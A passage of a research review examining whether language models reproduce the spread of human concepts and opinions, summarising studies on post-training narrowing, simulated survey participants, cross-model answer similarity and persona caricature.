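The reweighting formula never reduces a probability to zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that every answer the old model could give remains possible at the optimum. In the worked example, "not a chair" still has a probability of 0.4%. Post-training would therefore make the other schemes harder to reach without removing them.

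But developers calculate the reward and the penalty only on training prompts, while the model uses the same parameters for every prompt. Training on English questions about furniture could therefore damage the categories the model uses in Dutch, and the penalty would not measure that damage.

Some evidence suggests that much of the variety survives. In verbalized sampling, a technique from Zhang and colleagues, the user asks a model for several answers and their probabilities instead of a single answer. In creative writing, this recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity without further training. But a model that can still write varied jokes may have lost the way some group categorizes furniture.

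On the character view, enough evidence in the prompt can bring a scheme back. Suppose ten training answers made the first group 59,000 times as likely as the second. If evidence in a prompt counts as much as evidence in training, six answers of "not a chair", each seven times as likely to come from the second group, would shift the odds to about two to one in that group's favour. If training has instead overwritten the second group's categories, the model might still copy "not a chair" from the examples, but it would not sort unfamiliar furniture as members of that group do.

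## Whether one model can reproduce a population's spread of concepts

If other schemes survive post-training, a researcher might draw them out by having one model answer as many different people. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) tried this in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, the most direct test so far of whether a model can stand in for a population whose members have different concepts. They gave simulated participants two tasks that psychologists had already given to people. In one, participants choose the colour that goes with a word. The other is the similarity task that Marti and colleagues used for animals and politicians.

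### Disagreement between people and indecision within them

In the colour task, people saw a word such as "chalk" or "obligation" and clicked on the one of 88 colours they most associated with it. Each person answered twice for every word, as in Marti and colleagues' study, so the researchers could separate disagreement between people from inconsistency within them. Murthy and colleagues call a population heterogeneous if its members have different associations, and homogeneous if they all have the same ones, even if each person is undecided.

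Suppose half of all answers for the word "Tuesday" are red and half are blue, and the two colours are 100 units apart on a scale of perceived colour difference. Answers from two different people then differ by 50 units on average, whether each person always chooses the same colour or everyone chooses at random. But two answers from the same person don't differ at all in the first case, and differ by 50 units on average in the second. The sign of a heterogeneous population is therefore that answers differ more between people than within the same person.

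Murthy and colleagues turned this comparison into a score. For each person, they took the absolute gap between the difference within that person's own answers and the difference between people, then divided it by √2. They averaged the results over people and words. Human participants scored 15.82 across 199 words, an average gap of about 22 units.

The score can be the same for an undecided population as for a divided one. Two random choices between red and blue are either 0 or 100 units apart, which is 50 below or above the average of 50. The formula ignores the sign of these gaps before averaging them, so they don't cancel, and both populations score 35. A high score could therefore reflect erratic answers. But Murthy and colleagues also plotted the variation within and between individuals for each word. One person's answers clearly varied less than different people's answers did, while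 for the models the two kinds of variation were nearly equal. These plots are better evidence than the score that the simulated populations were homogeneous.

The measure for the similarity task is the estimated probability that a population has more than one version of a concept. The human figures were 0.69 for politicians and 0.43 for animals. These are strangely low, since Marti and colleagues had found at least five versions of every animal concept. They may be closer to the probability that two random people have different versions. They are still useful for comparing the models with people, but it would be unwise to take them literally.

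### The simulated participants

The experiment used ten openly available models from 2023 and 2024, grouped into five pairs. Each model had about seven billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). In most pairs, developers had trained both models on example answers and one of them also on preferences between answers.

One way to simulate different participants was to raise the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. At a temperature of 1, the software samples from the model's own probabilities. At 2, it takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%, so a 90% to 10% split becomes 75% to 25%.

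The other way was to put different text before the question. For some simulated participants, the text was a persona with a randomly chosen race, gender, home town, age and occupation. For others, used as controls, it was the first sentence of an unrelated Wikipedia article, either intact or with its words scrambled.

No model reached the human score on colours. The models' answers were often sensible but narrow, especially for abstract words. People associated "optimism" with many colours, while the models used only a few. The models tended to match "fame" with gold and "jealousy" with green, perhaps because the words often occur together in text. For "skin", however, some models gave a wider range of tones than the human participants did.

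Most models fell well short of people on similarity. A few models without preference training reached the human level, although the paper's abstract says none did. One of the clearest patterns in the human data was greater diversity for politicians than for animals, and the models generally failed to show it.

Preference training was associated with lower diversity on both tasks. The estimated effect was −0.495 on the colour score and −0.079 (about eight percentage points) on the probability of several concepts. If the colour estimate is in the same units as the score, it is small compared with the human score of 15.82, and most of the shortfall must have another cause. The lower diversity could also mean only that preference training made the answers less erratic.

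Murthy and colleagues tested ten models but had to drop the only base model from both tasks and another model from the colour task, because at least 70% of their answers were invalid. That left only three complete pairs for colours and four for similarity, and in all of them the preferences came from AI systems instead of people. The results therefore provide little evidence about base models or the effects of human ratings. The questions were also only in English, and the human data came from participants in the United States or from researchers based there.

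Changing the prompt affected colour diversity more than raising the temperature did (the estimated effects were 0.294 and 0.093). On similarity, both effects were tiny, and a higher temperature slightly reduced diversity. Surprisingly, unrelated and scrambled sentences increased diversity more than personas did. If a persona brought out a different conceptual scheme, it should have increased diversity more than scrambled words did. The scrambled words may have made the models more erratic, which can also raise the colour score, and they produced more invalid answers.

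### Why the disagreement looked like noise

On the similarity task, the simulated participants disagreed with one another at least as much as people did. But the clustering procedure usually found only one concept among them, because it groups participants by patterns across their answers, not just by how much they disagree.

A population could split evenly on each of ten questions about finches in at least two ways. If it has two concepts of a finch that differ on all ten, two people will agree on every question when they share a concept and on none when they don't. If everyone answers at random instead, most pairs will agree on about five. Average agreement is 50% in both cases, but one of a person's answers helps predict the others only in the first case. The models' answers resembled the random case.

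Murthy and colleagues seem to have put each question to the model separately, and in the temperature runs the prompt did not distinguish one participant from another. Every answer to a question was therefore drawn independently from the same probabilities, so differences within and between participants had to be about equal, however many concepts the model had learned.

The persona runs were a fairer test, because a persona could have made a simulated participant's answers consistent with each other. But even a perfect text predictor might fail it. A person's age, race and job are probably weak predictors of which concept of a finch she has, and Murthy and colleagues suspect that such attributes miss the causes of conceptual differences. If so, the predictor would give nearly the same mixture of answers for every persona and sample from it separately for each question. The failure is therefore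 good evidence that demographic personas don't select stable concepts in these models, but weaker evidence that the models have only one concept to select. A more informative test would be to show a model ten of a real person's answers about finches and check whether it predicts her other 26 better than the population averages do.

### Answers that hardly vary at all

In an earlier experiment, a model's answers to some survey questions barely varied. In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) gave GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, surveys from 14 psychology studies, running each survey about 1,000 times at a temperature of 1. They could compare its answers with those of the thousands of people in Many Labs 2, a project that had repeated the studies.

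In six of the 14 studies, at least 99% of the runs gave the same answer to a central question. Park and colleagues call this the "correct answer" effect, because the model responded to matters of opinion as if they had a correct answer. For example, in every run the model answered that it was impermissible to push a large man in front of a trolley to save five people, whereas 17% of people in Many Labs 2 thought it permissible. The answers were still unanimous when the researchers asked the model to respond as people with random combinations of age, race, religion and education.

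Some of this uniformity came from the order of the answer options rather than a fixed opinion. When asked for its political orientation, the model called itself strongly conservative in 99.6% of runs. When the researchers reversed the options, it called itself strongly liberal in 99.3%, because it was choosing whichever option came last. The researchers tested nine uniform answers this way. Six stayed the same, but the other three changed and would have looked like firm views if the researchers had used only one order.

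The accident with political labels also tested switching, and the label the model gave itself was at most a weak cue. After labelling itself, the model rated how relevant various considerations are to right and wrong. Its ratings for purity averaged 2.88 when it had called itself liberal and 3.07 when it had called itself conservative, a difference of 0.19 points. Among people, liberals averaged 1.44 and conservatives 2.88, a difference of 1.44 points in the same direction. On respect for authority, human conservatives were almost a full point higher than liberals, but the model's two sets of answers were practically identical.

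### Related tests on later models

Nobody appears to have repeated both of Murthy and colleagues' tasks on models from 2025 or 2026. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (September 2026) still cites their study as its evidence that alignment training compresses conceptual diversity. However, later experiments have used related tasks, some with much newer models.

*When Do LLM Personas Support Visualization Design?* (Salim and Mueller, 2026) is the closest study to the colour task. It gave three small OpenAI models 43 personality profiles, such as high openness with low anxiety, and collected 30 colours per profile for each of six concepts, including "carrot" and "serenity". If personality affects the models' colour choices, profiles that differ more should produce colours that differ more. This held for all six concepts in GPT-4.1-mini, although the correlations were weak (0.12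 to 0.21). It held for two concepts in GPT-5-mini and for none in GPT-4o-mini.

Salim and Mueller also calculated what share of the variation in hue lay between profiles. It averaged 23% in GPT-4.1-mini, 5% in GPT-4o-mini and 3% in GPT-5-mini. With 43 profiles and 30 colours each, chance alone would produce about 3%, so GPT-5-mini, the newest model, showed essentially no shift by this measure. They had to vary GPT-5-mini's answers by a different method, which makes the comparison between models less secure. Without human answers for comparison, they also could not tell whether 23% is too much or too little.

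Word associations give a clearer comparison with people. In *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026) took 490 words for which about 100 people had each given the first word that came to mind. They then asked three models for an association to each word 100 times. The table shows the average number of different answers per word and a typicality score, which is higher when many people gave the same answers.

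| Respondents | Different answers, temperature 1 | Typicality, temperature 1 | Different answers, temperature 2 | Typicality, temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38.4 | 1.67 | – | – |
| Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 14.5 | 1.50 | 33.8 | 0.63 |
| Llama (8 billion) | 6.8 | 1.81 | 27.5 | 1.00 |
| Qwen (32 billion) | 1.4 | 2.56 | 2.6 | 2.47 |

When given the word "beach", 47% of people answered "sand", while Qwen gave that answer every time. Rodriguez and colleagues describe Qwen as acting like a single prototypical person. At a higher temperature, Mistral gave nearly as many different answers as people did, but many of the additional answers were ones that few or no people had given. The researchers suggest that larger models give more uniform answers, but they tested only one large model, and it came from a different developer, so they couldn't separate the effect of size from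 other differences in training.

Fukushima, Eshita and Fukuhara (2024) had found a similar pattern in *Advancements and limitations of LLMs in replicating human color-word associations*, which compared OpenAI models with more than 12,000 Japanese participants. Newer models were better at choosing the word that most people associated with a colour, but their answers tended to be more concentrated. However, the researchers set the temperature to zero, so the models nearly always gave their most probable answer. The result is therefore better evidence of the models' top choices than of how they spread probability across the possible words.

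The best evidence on recent models comes from a task that involves concepts only indirectly. In *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?*, Qiu, Brisebois and Sun (2025) asked models to list words beginning with F as each of 106 real participants might have done. The prompt gave the participant's age, education and number of correct words. Together, the participants produced 476 different words. The most varied model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, produced 226, while GPT-5.2 produced at most 158 and Gemini 3 Pro only 73. Choosing a model at random for each participant didn't reach human-level variety either, probably because the models' vocabularies overlapped so much.

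Models have become better at reproducing average results. GPT-3.5 reproduced only three of the eight original findings that Park and colleagues could analyse. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites later projects in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of published main effects, often with larger effects than people show. Low spread in a model's answers could explain some of that excess, because a common measure of effect size divides the difference between two conditions by the spread within them. In Park and colleagues' survey on whether an expensive scarf is a more generous gift than a cheap coat, the effect size was 0.78 for people and 9.25 for GPT-3.5.

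The low spread is common but not universal. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) reviewed 21 simulation studies. Nine of them assessed variance, and two of those found it comparable to people's. Both used demographic personas, but so did several of the studies that found too little variance.

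## How alike models' open-ended answers are

Most of the experiments on simulated populations asked for a rating, a colour or a word, but chatbot users often ask for something with no fixed set of answers, such as a slogan or a metaphor. A model that had learned many people's ways of seeing things could answer such requests in many ways, so several research groups have measured how much models' answers vary.

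### The Artificial Hivemind

For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had typed to a chatbot. They gave 100 of these requests to more than 70 models, of which they describe 25 in detail, and sampled 50 answers per request from each model. They sampled at temperature 1, but at each step allowed only the most likely words that together made up 90% of the probability. This common setting removes some rare answers and so reduces the variety they could measure.

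To compare answers, the researchers used an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. Each list can be treated as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. The similarity of two texts with lists *a* and *b* is then the cosine of the angle between their arrows,

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

where *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of matching numbers and |*a*| is the length of the arrow. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated.

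When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Different models' answers were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Some phrases matched word for word. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of phone cases. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the answers formed two main clusters on a two-dimensional map, a larger one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

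Jiang and colleagues also collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers. Reward models' scores correlated less well with the average human rating among answers that people had rated as similarly good than across all the answers. If reward models give unequal scores to equally good answers, training on those scores would narrow a model's output without improving its quality, by the reweighting formula given earlier. But correlations usually fall when the answers differ little in quality, so some of this drop would have appeared even with a good reward model.

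### What survives a stricter comparison

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the metaphor test on 15 mostly newer models. They also obtained Jiang and colleagues' original answers from 43 models. The two-dimensional map was misleading, since on the new data such maps captured only 25% to 41% of the variation between answers, and clustering methods that used the full embeddings found many more than two groups.

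Schaeffer and colleagues then had a language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the new answers and 90.2% of the original ones. Thieves appeared in 4.5% of the original answers and weaving in only 3.3%. Other images, such as glaciers and candles, were also rare.

This corrects the description, but the models still don't look much more varied. The rarer images came largely from five models that often replied with a list of metaphors. Among the 617 new answers that settled on one metaphor, the river's share rose to 85.1%, and 26 of the 37 images disappeared. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics the researchers tried, so models probably repeat themselves less on most subjects.

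The more serious objection is that answers expressing different ideas can also pass the 0.8 threshold. Jiang and colleagues had compared this threshold with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is 0.1 to 0.2. But any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as a river and a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them passed 0.8, depending on how the researchers decided which ideas were different. In one of the original experiments, 61.2% of all pairs passed, which is two to three times the share. The models' answers therefore still converge on the same ideas to some extent, but much less than the original comparison suggested.

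We can't tell from an average similarity of 0.8 alone how many pairs of answers share an idea. If pairs with different ideas have a similarity of 0.7 and pairs with the same idea have a similarity of 0.85, an average of 0.8 means that two-thirds of the pairs share an idea. If pairs with the same idea have a similarity of 0.9 instead, the same average means that only half do.

Neither study had human answers for comparison. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and if many people were asked for a metaphor for time, they might choose a river nearly as often as the models did. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them.

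Jiang and colleagues found that answers stayed much alike even with min-p sampling, a method meant to make outputs more diverse. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that min-p increases diversity. They reworded the request instead, for example by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five rewordings tended to spread the answers out in the embedding space. Under the strongest ones, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. However, the number of different ideas did not reliably increase, and the share of unclassifiable answers roughly doubled, so it is unclear whether the rewordings brought out many new ideas.

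### Human answers in thirteen languages

In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) took human answers from OpenAssistant2, a set of conversations written by volunteers. They chose 30 prompts in each of 13 languages, nearly all with at least three human replies, and sampled 50 answers to each prompt from 23 openly available models. They used the same embedding model as Jiang and colleagues.

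| Pairs of answers to the same prompt | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Same model, sampled twice | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

Comparing different models with different people is fairer than comparing one model with several people, because a person who answered the same prompt twice would probably repeat herself too. The fairer comparison reduces the gap from 0.200 to 0.093, which is still clear evidence that models' answers are more alike than people's, at least on this measure.

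Some of the gap may come from style. People's answers had an average similarity of 0.657, even though some people must have had the same idea. Schaeffer and colleagues found a higher similarity, 0.70, for models' answers with different ideas. The two studies used different prompts, so this only hints that models write alike even when their ideas differ. The models' answers were also about four times as long as the volunteers', but when Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters, the gap between one model and several people barely changed on two other measures of similarity. They did not repeat this check for the comparison between different models.

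With only three human answers per prompt, the figure for each prompt is noisy, although averaging over 390 prompts removes much of the noise. The larger problem is that three volunteers cannot show the range of ideas among speakers of a language, or how common each idea is.

Basque was the exception, because different models' answers in it were less alike than people's. Repeated answers from a single model were still more alike than people's, by 0.076, compared with 0.251 in English. Models translate into Basque relatively badly, and the smallest ones sometimes produced incoherent text, which an embedding model scores as diverse. But incoherence doesn't explain all the differences between models. Within a language, the models that translated into it better tended to give more uniform answers, even after the researchers removed cases in which a model often failed to answer in the right language.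 A model that gets better at a language may therefore become less varied in it, though the study found only a correlation. That correlation disappeared when the researchers averaged over models and compared languages, so it does little to explain why Basque stands out.

If we treat each language as a cue, these results show how much a model's answers vary under one cue, but not how much they change from one cue to another. The volunteers wrote different prompts in each language, so the results don't compare answers to the same prompt across languages. A model could recommend one breakfast to everyone who asks in French and another to everyone who asks in Japanese, or the same breakfast to both, and its similarity scores could be the same either way.

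### Naming a tree

Parikh avoided embeddings by asking for one-word answers and counting exact matches. The October 2026 edition of his One-Word Census covers 105 models and 96 short English prompts, such as "Name a tree". Each model answered most prompts eight times. "Oak" made up 95% of all answers about trees. When asked simply to pick a word, models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. Oak was just as dominant when models could reply at any length, so the one-word limit did not create the agreement about trees.

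For 20 categories, Parikh compared the models' answers with examples that American students had listed around 2004. On average, the most common answer in a category made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students' first answers. When listing trees, 31% of the students named oak first. The model figure counts repeated answers from each model, so Parikh also gave each model a single vote in the 14 categories for which he had full data. The models' votes were then as varied as if they had been split evenly among 2.2 answers, compared with 8.9 for the students' first answers.

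The models and the students had the same top answer in only five of those 14 categories, so the models were not simply exaggerating the students' favourites. They were not choosing the most frequent word in text either. "Carrot" made up 92% of their 828 answers about vegetables, while "potato", a more common word, appeared only four times.

When asked to name a country, the models gave unusually varied answers for this test. Two-thirds of the students named the United States, where they lived, but the models named it only twice in 820 attempts and spread their other answers over Japan, France, Canada and elsewhere. The first country a person thinks of depends on where they are. If students everywhere tended to name their own country, the models' answers would still not match any national group's.

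Some of the uniformity depends on how companies run their models. Parikh found that 22 of 25 models gave less conventional answers when he switched off the reasoning they normally do before replying. The figures therefore describe models as companies serve them, and the same models may be able to produce a wider range of answers.

### Where in training the variety disappears

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 versions of Olmo 3, whose developers published its intermediate stages. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, from arithmetic to story writing, and measured variety by the average distance between the answers' embeddings. The table shows how much each stage changed this variety, as a percentage of the base model's.

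| Version | Example answers | Preference training | Rewards for checked answers | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (rewards only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think version's examples came from only two other models, while the Instruct version's came from a broader mix of sources. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data matters as much as the method, which supports the earlier suggestion that narrow examples cause much of the narrowing. The comparison is imperfect because the developers started the Instruct version from the Think version, which had already trained on its own examples. Some of the lost variety was also mistakes. On one programming task, only 38% of the loss remained when the researchers looked at correct answers alone.

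Training with rewards alone removed little variety, but we can infer little from this about the effect of training on people's ratings. The developers trained most RL-Zero versions on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where the reward depends on whether an answer passes a check. Such a reward does not favour one style of story over another, so it is unlikely to make the model's stories more alike.

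Other work suggests that post-training strengthens preferences the base model already has. Parikh compared the probabilities base models gave to the most popular answers in each category. The base models already ranked the census's top answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, against 17% by chance. For the largest model whose training stages he examined, training on examples left this share at 68% but concentrated more probability on the top answer. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (Samanta, Holtzman and West, 2026) compares this kind of change to a liquid crystallizing.

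In controlled experiments, Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found that example answers could reveal or amplify convergence but not introduce it. Parikh's result for the word "serendipity" is compatible with this finding, though it looks like a counterexample. When Parikh asked the same large base model to pick a word, it never chose "serendipity" in 199 valid answers, but after training on examples it did so 14% of the time. A word with a 1% chance of being picked would fail to appear in 199 answers about one time in seven, so the examples may have amplified a preference that was too weak to notice. The examples also contained a likely source for the word, a simulated tool for generating random words that returned "serendipity" more often than any other word.

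Fortier and colleagues also got base models to give uniform answers, much as assistants do, by prompting alone. The same model can therefore give varied answers under one prompt and uniform answers under another, even before any post-training. We would expect this if a prompt can select a character with predictable habits.

### Alike in wording or alike in concepts

Answers with similar embeddings can still disagree. On a set of questions that included contested values, the answers from the Think version of Olmo 3 varied 78% less than the base model's, as measured by embeddings. But Karouzos and colleagues also used a classifier that judges whether one statement contradicts another, and found that the answers still contradicted one another on balance. They could not tell whether the answers reflected several points of view or were merely incoherent.

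Exact matches don't have this problem, but they show only which example comes first, so the census is good evidence that models share typical examples but weak evidence that they draw the same boundaries. A model that says "oak" every time may or may not count a palm or a banana plant as a tree. The Belgian students who disagreed about darts and hiking might all have said "football" if asked to name a sport. Conversely, two people with the same concept of a tree may name different trees because different ones grow where they live.

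Models' judgements can also be alike. In *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), different models' ratings of emotions correlated with one another at 0.72 on average, and with people's ratings at 0.47. Such ratings are closer to a conceptual scheme than a favourite metaphor is, because they concern how a model relates situations to feelings.

A model's first answer may also leave out other things it would say. *Reach Into The CHOIR* (2026) describes a method in which models repeatedly write ranked lists under varied prompts and temperatures. According to the paper, a model may first answer a broad question with a familiar default, while further questioning reveals less common concepts that the particular model keeps naming. If these concepts are stable, models differ more than their first answers suggest.

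Parikh's results are less encouraging. When he asked 44 models to name an unusual fruit, they gave 12 different fruits, up from four when he asked for any fruit, but 44% of the answers were "durian". Adding "unusual" had mostly replaced one default with another, much as a caricaturing model would. Durian is a familiar market fruit in much of Southeast Asia, so calling it unusual reflects the viewpoint of people who live elsewhere. The models' answers largely reflected that viewpoint, at least when the question was in English and did not mention who was asking.

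## Role-played members of social groups compared with real members

A user who wants another viewpoint can tell a model to speak as a member of a particular group, and some researchers now do this instead of surveying people. Checking whether the model's answers resemble the group's requires asking real members the same questions.

### Silicon samples

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, made the optimistic case. They wrote short first-person descriptions of thousands of real American survey participants and had GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released in 2020, answer in their place. They called the result a silicon sample. Their core assumption, which is close to the switchable-schemes hypothesis, was that a model's text comes from a combination of many probability distributions, and that the right context can select a particular group's distribution.

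Argyle and colleagues use "algorithmic fidelity" for how accurately the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social backgrounds in a model mirror those in human groups. They required four things of a model:

- People cannot tell its answers from human ones.
- Readers can infer the simulated person's background from the answers.
- The answers follow naturally from the description in the prompt.
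- Ideas, demographics and behaviour are related to one another as they are in human data.

In one test, GPT-3 and real people each listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans. Human judges thought that people had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. They also guessed the writer's party correctly for 60.1% of the human lists and 52.8% of GPT-3's. Random guessing would have been right about a third of the time.

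Argyle and colleagues had GPT-3 predict how participants had voted in three presidential elections from descriptions that included each person's party identification. The predictions matched participants' own reports 85% to 89% of the time. Agreement was 97% for strong partisans but only 53% to 62% for independents, so GPT-3 may have captured little more than partisans' tendency to vote for their party. The study also counted any predicted probability of a Republican vote above 50% as a Republican vote. If people with the same description had split 70% to 30%, this rule would have made them look unanimous. The agreement figures therefore can't show whether GPT-3 reproduced disagreement within groups.

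In the most demanding test, GPT-3 was given a participant's answers to eleven survey questions and asked for the twelfth. The researchers measured how strongly each pair of answers was associated, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-3's associations differed from the human ones by only 0.026 on average, although positive and negative differences could partly cancel.

Later survey comparisons were less encouraging. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar and colleagues asked models political questions while steering them toward 60 demographic groups. The steering moved the models' answers closer to those of the real groups but did not fully align them, according to Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson's *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024). Bisbee and colleagues reported in 2024 that synthetic answers varied too little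 and depended on the wording and timing of the prompt, according to Suchecki and Florès's *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026).

### Members and outsiders

Santurkar and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, which leave out people's reasons and ways of speaking. Wang and colleagues asked for free text. They studied 16 identities in the United States, defined by race, gender, both, age, or disability. For each identity, they recruited 100 members and 100 outsiders, 3,200 participants in total. The outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. The researchers also told four models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two smaller open ones) to speak from the perspective of someone with that identity, and collected 100 answers to each question.

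The researchers used nine types of question. One was about what it is like to have a given identity in American society, and two were about political issues on which the groups tend to differ, such as immigration. Three required more constrained responses, such as whether a message is offensive, and covered only race and gender. The researchers used the remaining three for a separate test without human answers.

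They expected the models' answers to resemble those of outsiders because an identity label in a text usually refers to the person the text is about, not the person who wrote it. To test this, they converted all the answers into embeddings, measured the distance from each model answer to the closest member's answer and the closest outsider's answer, and compared the average distances. They repeated the comparison with five other measures, based on shared words, average distances between embeddings, and ratings of the answers on a five-point scale.

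Six measures and four models gave 24 comparisons per identity for the question about life in America and 48 for the two political questions combined. The table shows in how many of them the models were significantly closer to outsiders than to members.

| Identity | Life in America | Political questions |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
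| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |
| Member of Generation Z | no majority | 27 of 48 |
| Woman | no majority | 26 of 48 |

When GPT-4 role-played a person with impaired vision talking about immigration, it mentioned not being able to see pictures of crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues suggest that outsiders write about some groups more than members do. White Americans, for instance, rarely mention their own race.

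On the constrained questions, the models did not resemble outsiders more than members, because naming an identity barely changed their answers. Deciding whether a message is offensive resembles sorting things into categories more than writing a paragraph on immigration does. But members and outsiders also differed least on these questions, so there was little difference for the models to reproduce or miss.

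Even on the other questions, members and outsiders often did not differ significantly, and for those identities it matters little which group a model was closer to. Some of the human participants also seem to have used chatbots. One of the researchers read eight sets of 100 answers and judged that chatbots had probably written eight of the outsiders' answers about being a woman and none of the women's own. For non-binary people, the counts were six and two. For men and Millennials, members submitted more of the suspected answers than outsiders did. Models' answers are likely to resemble each other, and two of the six measures use only the closest answer, so a few chatbot answers could have produced part of the effect.

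Wang and colleagues also tried replacing the label with a name, such as Ebony Washington instead of "a Black woman". Writers' names appear alongside their text more often than their race does, so a name might be a better cue for what members themselves write. Names often moved the answers for Black men and women closer to those of real members, though not all the way and not in every model. Names helped less for White men and women. They tried only two names per group, but the result suggests that the models had learned something about how Black Americans describe their own lives that the label did not bring out.

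### Flattened groups

To measure flattening, Wang and colleagues compared how much a model's 100 answers varied with how much 100 members' answers did. They counted words and phrases that few other answers contained, calculated the average distance between the answers' embeddings and the embeddings' total variance, and counted how many points of a five-point scale the answers covered. Nearly every model's answers varied less than the members' answers on every measure for nearly every identity. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 typically covered only three of the five points. When asked about being non-binary, models often described how hard it is when people ignore their pronouns. The human answers varied more, and one participant used both "he" and "they".

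Raising GPT-4's temperature to 1.4 made it use as many rare words and phrases as people did, but only because its answers became incoherent. It still fell short of people on the other three measures.

Wang and colleagues blame the flattening on training to predict text, which they think rewards a model for giving the most likely answer. But as the earlier calculations showed, a model scores best in such training by matching the real probabilities, so post-training is a more plausible cause. All four models had been post-trained, so the study can't test this directly.

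GPT-3 had no such training. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) re-scored the answers that Argyle and colleagues had simulated with GPT-3 on four survey questions, and found that their standard deviation was typically 99% of the human one. In three datasets with answers from later models, the figure was 49% to 63%. The questions differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Wang and colleagues also object that identity prompts essentialize, meaning that they present an identity as a fixed set of innate traits. For example, a company that prompts a model with different races merely to collect varied reactions to a product is treating race as the reason people react differently. The researchers therefore tested whether prompts need identities to produce varied answers. They asked the models three questions, such as what harm an app for renting other people's personalities might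 do, using several kinds of prompt.

Every model could produce its widest range of answers without being assigned a race, gender, age or disability. Random short biographies usually produced the most variety, partly because the answers repeated details from them. For one model, star signs and Myers-Briggs personality types also produced a wide range. Star signs presumably have little to do with what people think of an app, so the variety they produced matched no real difference between groups. A model's answers can therefore switch between a Gemini and a Scorpio persona when there may be no real group whose conceptual scheme they reflect.

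### How to measure a caricature

In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) proposed a way to detect caricature in free text. They had GPT-4 write forum comments and interview answers on various topics as 14 kinds of person and as an unspecified "person".

A role-played persona is a caricature only if its answers are recognizable. Cheng and colleagues trained a classifier to tell a persona's answers from those of an unspecified person. In the interview format, it was right more than 95% of the time for every persona, compared with 50% for guessing. This accuracy alone does not show that the personas are caricatures, because real groups may also differ on a topic.

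They then tested for exaggeration by finding the words typical of the topic and the words typical of the persona, and using the embeddings of those words to define a direction from topic to persona. If *c* is the average cosine similarity of a set of answers to this direction, the score is

exaggeration = (*c* − *c*<sub>topic</sub>) / (*c*<sub>persona</sub> − *c*<sub>topic</sub>),

where *c*<sub>topic</sub> comes from the unspecified person writing about the topic, and *c*<sub>persona</sub> from the persona writing with no topic at all. A score of 0 means that the answers keep to the topic as much as anybody's would. A score of 1 means that they are as much about the persona's identity as if there were no topic.

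In the forum comments, the non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest average scores. For example, when GPT-4 wrote about computers as a non-binary person, it focused on identity. Broad topics such as health produced more exaggeration than specific ones. But a low score does not rule out stereotypes. The woman persona scored low, even though one of its comments praised a new vacuum cleaner for making her cleaning routine easier.

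Cheng and colleagues had no answers from real members, so they could not tell how much each group differs from everyone else. Suchecki and Florès could compare models' answers with those of 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. They described each respondent to two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, giving the person's country, nine facts about their circumstances, and their answers to 21 questions about what mattered to them. The models then answered 15 attitude questions as that person.

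Suchecki and Florès used the descriptions to predict both the real and the simulated answers. The predictable part of the variance roughly corresponds to how much answers shift between cues, and the rest to how much they vary among people with the same description. The table shows both parts, scaled so that the total variance of the human answers is 1.

| Source of answers | Predictable from the description | Remainder | Total |
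|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.192 | 0.808 | 1.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.255 | 0.872 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.468 | 0.147 | 0.615 |

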